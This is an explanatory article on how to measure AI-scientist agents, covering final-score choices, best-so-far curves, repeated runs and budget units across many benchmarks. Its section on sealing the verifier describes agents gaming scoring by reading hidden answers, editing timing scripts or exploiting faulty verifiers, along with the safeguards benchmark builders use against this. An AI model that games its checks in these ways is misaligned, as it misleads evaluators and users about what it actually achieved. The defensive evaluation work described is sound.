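# Evaluating AI-scientist systems: the quality of the final result and the efficiency of the search

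## What an AI-scientist run looks like and what can be measured in it

An AI-scientist system is a language-model agent that repeatedly proposes, tests and revises candidate solutions or hypotheses with little human help. Many of the best-known ones write programs. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, sends a language model some of the better programs found so far, collects the altered versions it writes, runs and scores each one, and repeats. Other systems choose laboratory measurements or train small neural networks. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reserves the label "Scientist" for systems that plan, act, observe and refine on their own, and distinguishes them from assistants that search and summarize the literature under close human direction.

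Benchmarks for AI-scientist systems have mostly recorded one number per run, the best score reached before time or money ran out. Yang and Cao (2026), in *Efficiency Matters in Autonomous Research*, object that this number leaves out how much time or money the system used to reach that score. Judging their objection requires knowing what a run consists of and what an evaluator can record during it.

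### One run, step by step

*AutoLab* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave language models 36 long optimization tasks. In flash_attention, for example, the agent gets a slow but correct C program that computes attention, the operation by which a language model compares each position in a text with every other. The text in this task has 4,096 positions, so the comparisons would fill a table of nearly 17 million numbers. The agent has two hours and a single processor thread, and it may not store the whole table at once.

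The starting program takes about 750 milliseconds. A human-written reference solution, hidden from the agent, takes 100. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026 and the strongest of the 17 models in the study, reduced the time to 18 milliseconds in 44 rounds of editing and timing over roughly 40 minutes. Grok 4.20 ran the timing script once and stopped early.

In each round, the model reads the task and the results so far and proposes a changed program. A verifier, meaning the program, simulator, experiment or judge that scores an attempt, runs the candidate and returns a result. The system stores the candidate with its score, picks a stored candidate to work from, and repeats the process until it runs out of budget or has nothing left to improve. Yang and Cao summarize these steps as propose, score, select.

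In AutoLab, the agent times its own work with a local script during the run. The official verifier stays sealed until the end, when it tests the submitted program on inputs the agent has never seen. The scores an agent uses to guide its search can therefore come from a different scoring program than the score a benchmark publishes. The 18 milliseconds is a time from the agent's own log.

### Five parts behind one score

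A system's score depends on all of its parts together, so it is easy to credit the wrong one. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of language-model samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. But AlphaEvolve also uses stronger models, puts more context in each prompt, and changes whole files rather than a single function. The sample counts alone are not enough to determine how much each of these differences contributed to the reduction.

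The model writes the proposals. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) compares AlphaEvolve runs that used a cheap model and an expensive one on a problem in analysis where the goal is a better numerical constant. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls. The expensive one cost roughly 15 times as much per input token (a token is a word or piece of a word) and 30 times as much per output token, so if the calls were of similar length, the runs with the cheap model cost between a seventh and a fifteenth as much. Which model was more efficient depends on whether one counts calls or dollars. On a harder problem, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions, so its lower price hardly matters there.

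The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. Xu and colleagues ran four models in three scaffolds on 25 of their tasks. The mean score of Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, rose from 0.21 in one scaffold to 0.64 in another, on a scale from 0 to 1. That difference is larger than the 0.18 gap between the best and second-best models on the full benchmark. The ranking also changed, with GPT-5.4 ahead in the first scaffold and Kimi ahead in the second. Some of the difference comes from spending, because Xu and colleagues had added a prompt to the second scaffold telling the model to keep optimizing and not to submit early, and Kimi's cost per run rose from $0.40 to $2.05.

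The search policy decides which earlier candidate to build on next. A greedy policy always takes the best one so far. Beam search keeps several and extends them all, tree search balances promising branches against neglected ones, and evolutionary search draws parents from a varied population. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, started from the greedy policy and added one rule at a time, until they had 30 variants. They gave each variant the same number of attempts on 12 pairings of a model with a mathematical problem, more than 3.1 million attempts in all, and no variant was reliably best across the pairings. ("Harness" in this literature can mean the scaffold, the search policy, or both together.)

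In some systems the model itself plans the search, so there is no separate search policy to test. Changing the model also changes the search policy. *AgentDiscover* (2026) describes one such system, which reached better scores at lower cost than frameworks with a fixed algorithm.

The verifier defines what counts as progress, and the loop runs it on every attempt, so one flaw causes repeated errors. According to *VerifierBench* (2026), a faulty verifier can keep rewarding solutions that break the rules or keep rejecting valid ones. In the first case, a high final score may reflect how well the search found the flaw.

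Finally, the budget limits a run, and an evaluator can count it in attempts, tokens, money or hours. A study can set the limit in one unit and report usage in another. In one test, *PrimeScientist* (2026) caps a run at 1.5 million tokens and reports the number of attempts beside the best score, but does not match runs on hours or processor time.

A budget also changes how an agent behaves. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes an agent, running on Claude Opus 5, that looks for the best of 28 conditions on a laboratory plate, testing one per instrument injection. With 28 injections, enough to test them all, the agent went through the plate in order and found the best condition on the 21st. With fewer, it chose conditions it expected to be informative and typically found the best one around the 7th. A random order would find it at injection 14.5, or (1 + 28) / 2, on average.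 This is one model on one plate, but it is a good reason not to estimate how an agent would do in a short run from the first part of a long one.

The obvious way to separate the parts is to fix all but one. *Auto-Research Arena* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2026) comes close. It fixes the task environment, the verifier and a budget of 100 attempts, and varies the harness, first with Claude Opus 5 and then with GPT-6 Astra. A multi-agent harness called AutoScientists ranked first of seven with Opus 5 and fifth of six with GPT-6 Astra. Although the budget was the same, AutoScientists used about 85 of its 100 attempts on average with Opus 5 and only 30 with GPT-6 Astra.

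### The best-so-far curve

Suppose the verifier gives the attempts in a run the scores r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, with higher scores better. The best-so-far curve is the highest score reached after each attempt:

R(n) = max(r₁, r₂, …, rₙ)

The curve never falls, because R(n + 1) is the larger of R(n) and rₙ₊₁. It rises when an attempt sets a new record and otherwise stays flat. Where lower is better, as with running time, R(n) is the minimum score so far and the curve never rises. Yang and Cao call the curve a Pareto frontier of reward against budget; other papers call it a progress curve or the running best.

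Two invented runs of ten attempts show how it works.

| Attempt n | Run A: score | Run A: R(n) | Run B: score | Run B: R(n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
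| 10 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

Run A reaches 0.7 at its third attempt and does not improve on it in the remaining seven. Run B stays near the bottom for four attempts, then climbs to its best score, 0.8, at the ninth. B has the better final score, but A's curve is higher at every point up to attempt 8, and an evaluator who had stopped both runs there would have judged A better, 0.7 to 0.6. Trajectory scores, most often the area under the curve, measure A's early lead.

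Real runs differ in the same way. One of Chen and colleagues' tasks is to shorten the time that a small language model needs to train to a fixed quality, starting from a program that takes 600 seconds. With Opus 5, four harnesses ended on exactly 270 seconds, which they first reached after 12, 39, 50 and 99 attempts. The tie is partly due to rounding, since the benchmark checks quality only every 30 seconds of training and so misses smaller differences. Rounding is much less likely to explain the gap between 12 and 99 attempts.

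In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) collected such curves from 13 public sources and describe the typical shape as a staircase with long flat stretches and rare jumps. The jumps are hard to predict. Zhao and colleagues cut runs off at 5 to 20% of their budget and had language models and a curve-fitting program forecast the rest. Across sources, none of them beat a simple forecast that the score would not change, even though the comparison left out runs that never improved again, for which that forecast is exactly right. Gupta and colleagues found that early progress correlates strongly with final performance. The two findings are compatible, because forecasting that each run will keep its current score already ranks the early leaders highest. Both findings allow for cases like run B.

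The running-best curve leaves out the score of any attempt that doesn't beat the best so far. A's flat line at 0.7, for example, doesn't show that its seventh attempt fell to 0.4, and an evaluator who keeps only the running best can't recover the individual scores. The curve can also overstate the final result of a system that doesn't submit its best work. On flash_attention, Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a better result than the one it submitted because it wrongly decided that the better result broke the rules.

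The value of A's head start depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. On flash_attention, 44 rounds fitted into 40 minutes, so ten wasted rounds took about nine minutes. In the laboratory example, an injection takes about 15 minutes, so ten wasted injections take two and a half hours of instrument time. Yang and Cao extend the point to prototypes and clinical evaluation, where the number of tests someone can afford limits the whole search.

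### Two things called a trajectory

Papers on these systems use "trajectory" for two different records. Chen and colleagues mean the best-so-far curve, which plots the best qualifying result against attempts. The word can also mean the log of the agent's reasoning, commands, tool results and revisions, called the process trace below. Xu and colleagues use both senses in one paper. Their trajectories "diverge sharply" on a plot of running times, and their trajectory analysis includes reading 302 runs that scored zero and sorting them by cause of failure.

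The two records show different things about a run. On flash_attention, the curve for DeepSeek V4 Pro can show that improvements started late and were few, but not why. The process trace shows that the model spent most of its time reasoning at length before each command, and so ran few tests. However, the trace is not a convenient way to compare hundreds of runs.

### Research without a score

Everything above assumes that the verifier returns a number. Some mathematical questions are easy to score this way. To find a graph on 50 points with as many edges as possible and no triangles or four-sided cycles, a search can maximize the number of edges minus a penalty for each forbidden shape. Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it does best when the score is smooth enough to improve gradually and sometimes struggles otherwise. If the verifier returns only pass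 or fail, the score can't guide the search toward a solution, and the best-so-far curve has at most one step, at the attempt where the system succeeded.

Most questions do not come with a verifier. *Veritas* (2026) points out that such a task cannot enter the loop until somebody writes one, which is slow and expensive. *VerifierBench* notes that writing a verifier is also harder than solving the task in one respect, because a solver needs only one valid answer, while a verifier must accept every valid answer and reject the rest. Xu and colleagues accordingly describe their benchmark as a test of measurable research and make no claim about scientific discovery in general.

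The criteria change for open-ended work. Zhang and colleagues distinguish research, where it is possible to check that a system carried out a procedure correctly, from discovery, where the result must also be new and hold up when outsiders test it. Outside tests usually come after the run. Yang and Cao add that some ideas show their value only when later work builds on them, so the evidence needed to score them does not exist during the run.

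## Choosing tasks and scoring the final result

Much of a final score depends on what the evaluator decides before any agent starts work: what the agent begins with, which result counts as good, how to check a submission, and whether to judge the last submission or the best one. Xu and colleagues made these choices for the 36 AutoLab tasks, which fall into four groups. Fifteen tasks require faster systems code, such as sorting or compression. Ten are puzzles that depend on a single algorithmic insight. Seven cover steps in building language models, such as selecting training data, and four require faster programs on graphics processors. Time limits run from 2 to 12 hours.

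### The starting program and the hidden reference

Every AutoLab task starts from a program that gives correct answers but performs badly, so the agent can measure performance from the start. Its score reflects how much it improves on that program.

Without a working program to start from, the score also depends on whether the agent can get anything to run. *BioDyad* (Du, Al Ghiffari et al., 2026) tested agents on 76 tasks that supply biomedical data and a description but no program. In one condition, which kept only the first attempt on each task, 68% of attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol ran and produced a valid submission, compared with 18% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Failures scored zero, so the mean scores were 0.47 and 0.12. Dividing each mean by its success rate gives an average over successful attempts of 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.64 for DeepSeek. Most of the gap came from failed attempts, although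 DeepSeek's few successes may have been on the easier tasks.

The hidden reference solution for each AutoLab task shows that the task can be solved within the time limit. The starting program scores 0 and, on speed tasks, the reference scores 0.5, so a solution faster than the expert's can score higher. Xu and colleagues required references to beat the starting program by a wide margin, typically tenfold or more on systems tasks. On flash_attention the margin is 7.5-fold.

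Published research is another source of references. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its creators took 48 computer science papers with public code, deleted the part that implements each paper's contribution, and kept the deleted code as a private reference. The agent has five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that outperforms the original. An agent may partly remember the deleted code from its training data. Requiring it to outperform the original limits this problem, because an agent that only reproduces the published method will tie.

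AutoLab's contributors drew their tasks from engineering and research problems in their own work. At least two other experts reviewed each task against four criteria. A higher score had to require a better program, the reference had to reach its target reliably within the limit, and agents had to be unable to pass by attacking the scoring. The fourth criterion was stable measurement, because small differences between agents mean nothing if the reference's own score varies a lot between runs.

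### Sealing the verifier and checking correctness

An agent can raise its performance score without doing the work, for example by reading the expected answers or editing the timing script. Xu and colleagues use five safeguards against this. One is the sealed verifier, which also hides the reference outputs from the agent. In machine-learning tasks, a submission must pass a correctness check before the verifier records its score. The check uses different kinds of inputs from those the agent saw, so memorizing the visible cases does not help. Files that the agent must not change have cryptographic fingerprints, and any change to them results in a score of zero.

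The remaining safeguards are meant to find holes the designers missed. While building the benchmark, Xu and colleagues told a separate agent to find shortcuts in each task, and repaired or dropped any task it could solve without a real improvement. During the evaluation, they kept reading the agents' process traces and patched the verifier when they found a new trick. A patch changes the test, so scores from before and after it are comparable only if the evaluator rescores the earlier submissions.

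The same problem arises inside a run, when a system scores its own candidates. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent whose scaffold keeps the answers to its practice tests on a separate grading service. The agent submits predictions and gets back a score, so it can neither read the answers nor mark its own work.

A correctness check matters most when the target is speed, because skipping part of the work is an easy way to make a program faster. *BOXBOX* (2026) introduces PerfRace, a set of 100 tasks in which agents speed up real software projects. The score is the speedup over the original project if the output is correct, and zero otherwise. Each project has one fixed workload, such as a compiler compiling the database program SQLite. A fixed workload makes runs easy to compare, but an agent can tune a program to that workload without making it faster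 on others. AutoLab's sealed test inputs reduce this risk.

Correctness checks may not separate strong agents from one another. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) compared 16 coding agents on 32 program-optimization tasks. Most of their programs were correct, and the agents differed mainly in how much faster they made the code. Two Claude agents each at least doubled the speed on 22 or more tasks, while the other 14 agents did so on 8 to 17.

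### The last submission or the best one

AutoLab scores the program the agent leaves at the end, which can be worse than an earlier one. On flash_attention, Qwen 3.6 Plus discarded a better result than the one it finished with, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ran out of time with a slower version than one it had already found. PerfRace also scores the final state, but its software warns the agent five minutes before the end to stop optimizing and leave the project in working order.

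Scoring the last submission tests the agent's judgment as well as its search. This is the more realistic measure, because a user without a hidden verifier receives the program the agent chose to submit. Scoring the best submission measures what the search found. A benchmark can show both. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), a benchmark of physics engineering tasks, plots the best candidate so far during each run but bases its published scores only on final submissions.

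Scoring an agent by its best submission is fair if the agent could have identified that submission itself. In machine learning, an agent usually has labeled practice data and computes a validation score on part of it, while the evaluator keeps a separate hidden test. If the evaluator scores every candidate on the hidden test after the run and reports the highest score, the evaluator has used the test to choose the candidate, so that score is no longer an independent measure of it.

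Five invented candidates show the difference.

| Candidate | Validation score | Hidden-test score | Highest hidden-test score so far | Hidden-test score of the best candidate by validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

An agent that chooses by validation score submits candidate 4, which scores 0.70 on the hidden test. An evaluator who picks afterward by hidden-test score reports 0.76, from a candidate the agent had no reason to prefer. The fourth column shows the best hidden-test score so far, so it never falls. The last column shows the hidden-test score of the candidate with the highest validation score so far, so it can fall, as it does at candidate 4.

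Luck makes the error worse, because any score on a limited number of test cases depends partly on chance. Suppose 50 candidates all have a true score of 0.70, and chance adds an independent error to each with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest of the 50 hidden-test scores will be about 0.745 on average. A best-so-far curve would reach about 0.73 by the tenth candidate and keep climbing, even though all the candidates are equally good. Real candidates from one run often resemble each other and make the same mistakes on the test, which reduces the effect but does not remove it.

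To see whether more time would help their system, Du and colleagues let it search for 12 hours on 16 tasks, once per task. Every two hours, they recorded the highest hidden-test score among the candidates finished by then. Between 2 and 12 hours, the mean of these maxima rose from 0.927 to 0.937 on eight chemical-biology tasks and from 0.640 to 0.690 on eight tasks about disease, such as staging Alzheimer's disease. They call these figures retrospective and say that the curves describe the pool of candidates. The system chooses a program by validation score and retrains it on all the labeled data before submitting it, so it would not necessarily have submitted the program with the highest hidden-test score.

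The paper's main experiment gives a rough idea of how much choosing the wrong candidate matters. With the same model, a two-hour limit and the normal selection method, the system averaged 0.926 on the chemical-biology tasks, almost exactly the retrospective figure at two hours. On the disease tasks it averaged 0.594, against 0.640 in retrospect. The 0.046 gap is nearly as large as the 0.050 gained from ten more hours of search. Poor selection may explain part of it, but the figures come from different runs, and one failed submission, scored as zero, could lower an eight-task average by as much.

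Du and colleagues also plotted every candidate on four of the tasks and fitted a straight line to the scores over time, an analysis that does not depend on taking a maximum. All four lines rose, so the typical candidate was improving too. A curve showing how much extra time helps a user would record, at each two-hour mark, the hidden-test score of the candidate the system would have submitted then.

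### The average of three runs and the best of three

The same system can do well on a task in one run and badly in the next. Xu and colleagues therefore ran each of 17 models three times on every task, and the evaluation used 2,544 hours and 8.6 billion tokens. For each task they took both the mean and the highest of the three scores, then averaged each figure over the 36 tasks. The results for five of the models show how the choice between the mean and the highest score affects the evaluation.

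| Model | Average of three | Best of three | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.09 |

Claude Opus 4.6 leads on both measures, but the order of the other models depends on the measure. Kimi K2.6 is behind Gemini 3.1 Pro on average score and just ahead on best score. GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 are nearly level on average score but 0.09 apart on best score.

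Taking the maximum rewards variance. Suppose agent A scores 0.50 every time it tries a task. Agent B scores 0.90 on one run in three and 0.20 on the others, so its average is

(1/3 × 0.90) + (2/3 × 0.20) = 0.43

Agent A is better on average. With three runs, the chance that agent B never has a good one is (2/3)³, or about 0.30, so its expected best is

(0.70 × 0.90) + (0.30 × 0.20) = 0.69

Agent A's best score in three runs is still 0.50. Agent B's expected best score in ten runs is 0.89, although the agent itself is no better than it was with one run.

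The gap between a model's best-of-three and average scores gives a rough estimate of how much its results vary between runs. If scores on a task follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the best of three should exceed the average by about 0.85σ. This implies that σ is typically about 0.09 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.20 for GPT-5.4. AutoLab scores are limited to between 0 and 1, so they do not follow a bell curve exactly, but the difference between the models is large. Xu and colleagues also warn that reporting only the best of three makes models with inconsistent results look better.

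Best-of-k scoring makes sense when a user can run a system k times and check which result is best, as is often possible with fast programs and mathematical constructions. The k runs together use k times the budget of one run, so the fair comparison is with a single run given that larger budget. The *AI R&D Evaluation Report* from METR, an organization that tests AI models, used best-of-k scoring to compare human experts with o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024. The agents did better than the experts when both had two hours, but experts given eight hours exceeded the best agent scores. Most agent solutions scored close to zero, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts did. Best-of-k scoring favors a contestant that can make many quick attempts, because only one has to succeed.

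On pass-or-fail tasks, the equivalent of the best score is the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gave nine models four attempts at each of 69 programming tasks in which agents keep building on their own code. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded on 49 of its 276 attempts (17.8%) and Gemini 4 Argon on 28 (10.1%). But Gemini solved 19 tasks at least once (27.5%), compared with 17 for Claude (24.6%). Claude is therefore the better choice for someone who wants a task done on the first try, but someone who can run four attempts and test them all would get slightly more tasks done with Gemini.

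Even an average can mislead if the differences are small. *Accelerate Bench*, which uses a 100-point scale, separates two sources of noise. Rescoring the same programs changed an agent's result by about 1.5 points. Rerunning the agent from the start gave a standard deviation of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 for Hy4-Preview. If two agents both vary as much as GPT-6 Astra, the difference between single runs of each has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, so a two-point lead is weak evidence that one is better. Most agents with adjacent ranks in the benchmark are too close to tell apart.

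Repeating runs takes a lot of agent time when each one lasts hours. *OWE-Bench* (2026) has 26 engineering tasks with limits of 4 to 18 hours, so running each task once can take up to 257 agent-hours, and running each three times can take up to 771.

### Persistence and the first attempt

Xu and colleagues conclude from AutoLab that persistence through repeated cycles of measuring, editing and using the result predicts success better than the quality of an agent's first attempt. Across models, the average score rises with both the number of steps and the time spent working. Claude Opus 4.6 took a median of 57 steps per run, while GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20 often submitted after little exploration, with most of their time unused.

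Gemini 3.1 Pro doesn't fit this explanation well, because it came second overall with a median of only 12 steps. Causation could also run the other way, with capable models taking more steps because they keep finding changes worth trying.

The scaffold comparison on 25 tasks is stronger evidence on whether persistence raises scores, because one scaffold added a prompt to keep optimizing. With that scaffold, the average score was 0.20 higher than with the default scaffold for MiMo-V2.5 and 0.13 higher for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It was 0.03 lower for GPT-5.4, even though that model had often stopped early on the full benchmark. Either the prompt did not make GPT-5.4 work much longer or the extra work did not help. The scaffolds also differed in other ways, so persistence alone may not explain the other two models' gains.

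An evaluator who recorded only hours of work would count a run as persistent even if the system took few actions. In nine of its twelve runs on graphics-processor tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent so long reasoning that it took fewer than ten actions before the time limit. It scored 0.00 on that group of tasks.

### Medals and expert solutions

MLE-bench, which OpenAI researchers released in 2024, made this kind of endpoint scoring familiar. It consists of 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the best predictive model for a dataset. An agent trains a model and submits its predictions, and the benchmark compares their score with the original competitors' scores. The agent earns a medal if its score would have won bronze, silver or gold, and its medal rate is the share of competitions in which it earns one.

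*Pro² Agent* reached a medal rate of 70.7% with the standard 24-hour limit, which equaled the best reported result, and 76.0% with 48 hours, a gain of about four medals across the 75 competitions. A medal rate is easy to understand because it compares the agent with human competitors. But it scores each competition as a pass or a fail, so an agent that barely earns bronze gets the same credit as one that beats every human entrant.

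Newer benchmarks compare agents with an expert's solution instead of a medal threshold. Xuan (2026), in *REE*, presents the Research Entrance Exam, a set of 100 open problems drawn from active research in 23 scientific domains and reviewed by specialists in the field. The agent has up to 12 hours to improve a working program, and the benchmark compares the result with an established expert solution under similar conditions. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on 86% of the problems, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%. On average, both passed it within the first two hours. EconoTimes, in *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions on 86 of 100 Scientific Coding Tasks* (2026), reports that the other two agents, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.7, beat the experts on some tasks.

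Xuan also found that the two leading agents' best solutions mostly adapt or combine existing methods. That is useful research, and many human papers do the same. The 86% therefore measures how often an agent can improve on an expert's program, but gives little indication of how often it finds a new method.

How often a system beats experts also depends heavily on the experts and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the published code on 28 of the 48 FrontierCS 2 tasks (58%), with five hours instead of 12 and with the key part missing at the start. GPT-6.1 Sol beat the experts on 81% of the REE problems but averaged 0.40 on the *PhysDesignBench* tasks that require agents to reimplement published work, where 0.5 is the published baseline. Each of these figures is a result against one set of references under one time limit, so none is a general rate at which AI systems outperform scientists.

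### The limits of a final score

A final score measures what the user receives. For someone who will run an attention program billions of times, a program that takes 18 milliseconds is better than one that takes 50, and an extra hour spent searching for it hardly matters. If the verifier is sealed and the correctness check is sound, the final score is also hard to dispute, because anyone with the submission and the same hardware can measure it again.

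A final score does not show when the agent reached it. On the reimplementation tasks in *PhysDesignBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 0.379 after 30 minutes and 0.399 at the end, so it reached 95% of its final score in the first half hour. On the benchmark's design tasks, agents kept improving for much more of the available time.

A medal rate also does not record how much work went into the result. On difficult MLE-bench tasks, *Pro² Agent* reached medal level within five research iterations, while MARS, an earlier system, typically evaluated more than 70 versions of its code without consistently scoring as well. An iteration in one system may use far more resources than a version in the other, so the counts alone do not show which system uses fewer resources overall.

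A low final score can also have several causes. Xu and colleagues looked at why 302 AutoLab runs, about a quarter of all runs by the 11 main models, scored zero. Some agents ran out of time before submitting anything, some submitted a program that was wrong or no better than the starting point, and some broke a rule of the task. Half of the rule violations came from one GPU task that bans certain functions, which suggests that its rules are easy to miss. The remaining zeros came from server errors and crashes, which lower a model's average as much as wrong answers do.

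## Setting the budget: attempts, tokens, money or hours

Some AutoLab runs scored zero because the agent ran out of time, which might not have happened under a different limit. AutoLab's limits are in hours, but another evaluator could limit the same agents to 100 attempts, 1.5 million tokens or $50. The ranking might then change, because agents use these resources differently. One may reason for a long time before each attempt, while another makes constant attempts with a cheap model.

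### What each unit charges for

A limit on attempts caps how many candidates an agent can submit for scoring, but not how much it can think. This suits research in which experiments are the main expense, such as the search of the laboratory plate.

Counts of attempts are comparable only if an attempt means the same thing for every agent. *EdgeBench* (ByteDance Seed, 2026) is a set of 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and office work. It lets agents test their work locally as often as they like and separately counts submissions to a hidden judge, so two agents with the same number of submissions may have run very different numbers of experiments.

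When checking a result takes very little compute, the model uses most of it, so tokens or money are better units than the number of checks. *SciDesignBench* (van Dijk and Vrkic, 2026) has 520 tasks in 14 scientific fields, in which a model proposes a design, such as a drug dose or an optical coating, and a simulator tests it. Thirteen of the 14 simulators take about 130 milliseconds or less per run, and the other, which fits molecules to proteins, takes seconds.

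A token count, unlike a dollar figure, stays the same when prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, fell by 80% after its release (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*). But tokens are a poor common unit across models. At the prices used in that paper, a million output tokens cost $75 with Claude Opus 4.1 and $0.40 with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the same token limit would allow very different spending. A money budget accounts for this difference and can also include the cost of experiments, but a dollar figure needs a date and a price list.

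Hours are the right unit when a deadline limits the search or when someone rents a machine by the hour. But the time a run takes depends on things that have little to do with the agent, such as the hardware and how busy the model provider is. Kapoor and colleagues left response times off their leaderboard because they ran so many agents in parallel that the providers' rate limits could have slowed the agents down.

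An hours limit also doesn't restrict how many tokens an agent uses. ByteDance ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 *EdgeBench* tasks with a 200,000-token context and again with a million-token context. After 12 hours, the model scored 4.4 points higher on a 100-point scale with the larger context. A larger context usually means more input tokens per call, which an hours limit doesn't count.

### When the cheaper model costs more

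Runs A and B, the invented runs from the start, show how the choice of unit can reverse a comparison. A reaches a score of 0.6 on its second attempt and B on its eighth. Suppose A's model costs $20 per attempt, B's costs $2, and each experiment costs c dollars. The cost of reaching 0.6 is then

A: 2 × (20 + c) = 40 + 2c

B: 8 × (2 + c) = 16 + 8c

A and B cost the same when 24 = 6c, so c = 4. B is cheaper when an experiment costs less than $4, and A is cheaper when it costs more.

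| Cost of one experiment | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $40 | $16 |
| $1 | $42 | $24 |
| $4 | $48 | $48 |
| $10 | $60 | $96 |
| $100 | $240 | $816 |

If experiments are free, only model spending matters, and A costs 2.5 times as much as B. As experiments become more expensive, the ratio of A's total cost to B's approaches 8 to 2, the ratio of their attempt counts. An evaluator who counts attempts therefore assumes that experiments account for nearly all of the cost, and one who counts only model spending assumes that experiments are free.

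The break-even price also depends on the target. To reach 0.7, A needs three attempts and B needs nine, so their totals are 60 + 3c and 18 + 9c respectively, and the break-even price rises to $7. For a target of 0.8 there is no break-even price, because A does not reach it in its ten attempts.

### How a longer budget changes the ranking

If an experiment costs $10, each attempt costs $30 for A and $12 for B. With $60 to spend, A makes two attempts and reaches 0.6, while B makes five and reaches 0.3. With $120, A makes four attempts and reaches 0.7, while B makes ten and reaches 0.8, so which system scores higher depends on the budget.

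Van Dijk and Vrkic found a reversal of this kind between real models. A design succeeds on a *SciDesignBench* task only if it meets every target within a tolerance, which narrows from 30% on the easiest tasks to 15% on the hardest. The model gets no feedback in the one-turn setting, but in the longer settings the simulator reports after each round which targets the design missed and by how much. The table gives success rates, in percent, for five of the seven models on the ten fields where all seven can be compared.

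| Model | One turn | Up to 5 turns | Up to 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.0 | 66.5 | 69.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.8 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 | 71.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0 | 57.3 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 19.5 | 43.2 | 60.5 |

Sonnet 4.5 leads at one turn, and Opus 4.6 leads by 6.5 points at 20. Most of the improvement comes early, but after the fifth turn Opus gains another 10.5 points and Sonnet 4.5 only 3.0. Neither lead is decisive on its own, because the ten fields contain 200 tasks and each 20-turn score therefore has a standard error of about 3 points. The total swing of 11.7 points between the two models is harder to attribute to chance.

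With five turns, each model gets three separate attempts at a task, but with 20 turns it gets only one. Van Dijk and Vrkic found that one long attempt did better in some fields, while in others the model got stuck on a failing design and needed a fresh start.

Like METR's comparison of AI agents with human experts, other comparisons also change with the time allowed. Bespoke Labs' *Introducing AutoResearchExam* reports that different models do better in different time windows on its benchmark of 29 machine-learning research tasks, which runs for 24 hours. Bespoke Labs concludes that a single time limit can miss differences between models.

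Longer budgets can also bring small gains for a lot of extra running time. Doubling Pro² Agent's budget from 24 to 48 hours raised its medal rate on MLE-bench from 70.7% to 76.0%, a gain of three bronzes and one gold. The share of competitions in which it beat the median human entrant stayed at 84%. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran the agent once at each length, so some of the four-medal difference may be luck.

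A time limit can block a particular improvement, as in one of their competitions, where the task was to detect breast cancer in X-ray images. A small image model trained on high-resolution images raised the agent's validation score from 0.26 to 0.35. A larger model became unstable in training, and the attempt to stabilize it exceeded the agent's four-hour limit for testing one idea. A longer limit might have given the larger model a fair test.

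### A smooth average over uneven tasks

ByteDance's Seed research group measured how scores grow with time by running five models on all 134 *EdgeBench* tasks, three times each, for 12 hours per run. At fixed intervals, the testing software scored the agent's current files with the hidden judge without showing the agent the result, so the curve includes scores for times when the agent had submitted nothing.

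Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best-so-far score closely follows a log-sigmoid curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here t is the time spent, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, and t_mid is the time at which it reaches half the ceiling. The exponent β sets how steeply the curve rises. The curve is S-shaped on a logarithmic time axis, where equal steps to the right multiply the time by the same factor.

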